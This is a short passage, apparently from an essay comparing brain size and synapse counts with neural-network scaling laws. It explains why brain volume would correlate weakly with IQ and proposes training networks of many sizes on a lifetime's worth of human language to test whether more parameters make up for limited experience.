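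Differences between people are harder still to connect with scaling laws. One person rarely has twice as many neurons as another, and 10% more synapses would reduce a brain's size penalty by only about 3%, which other variation could easily hide. When engineers compare networks of different sizes, they keep the learning rule and every other setting the same. Human brains also vary in how their neurons respond, how well their fibres are insulated and how quickly their synapses change, and many genes influence each of these. Size would probably not stand out among these differences, so we would expect a weak correlation between brain volume and IQ whether or not neuron number matters across species. Averaging over a whole species cancels out much of this individual variation.

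One experiment could help decide between Cannell's reading and the view that many synapses make up for little experience. Researchers could train networks of one design, from 20 million to a trillion parameters, on the words that one person hears and reads by the age of 20, adjusting the training settings for each size. If the gains stopped at a few billion parameters, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would need another explanation, such as storing sensory information. If larger networks kept improving, and especially if they became better at learning new tasks from a few examples, a very large brain would look like a sensible way to learn from a short life.
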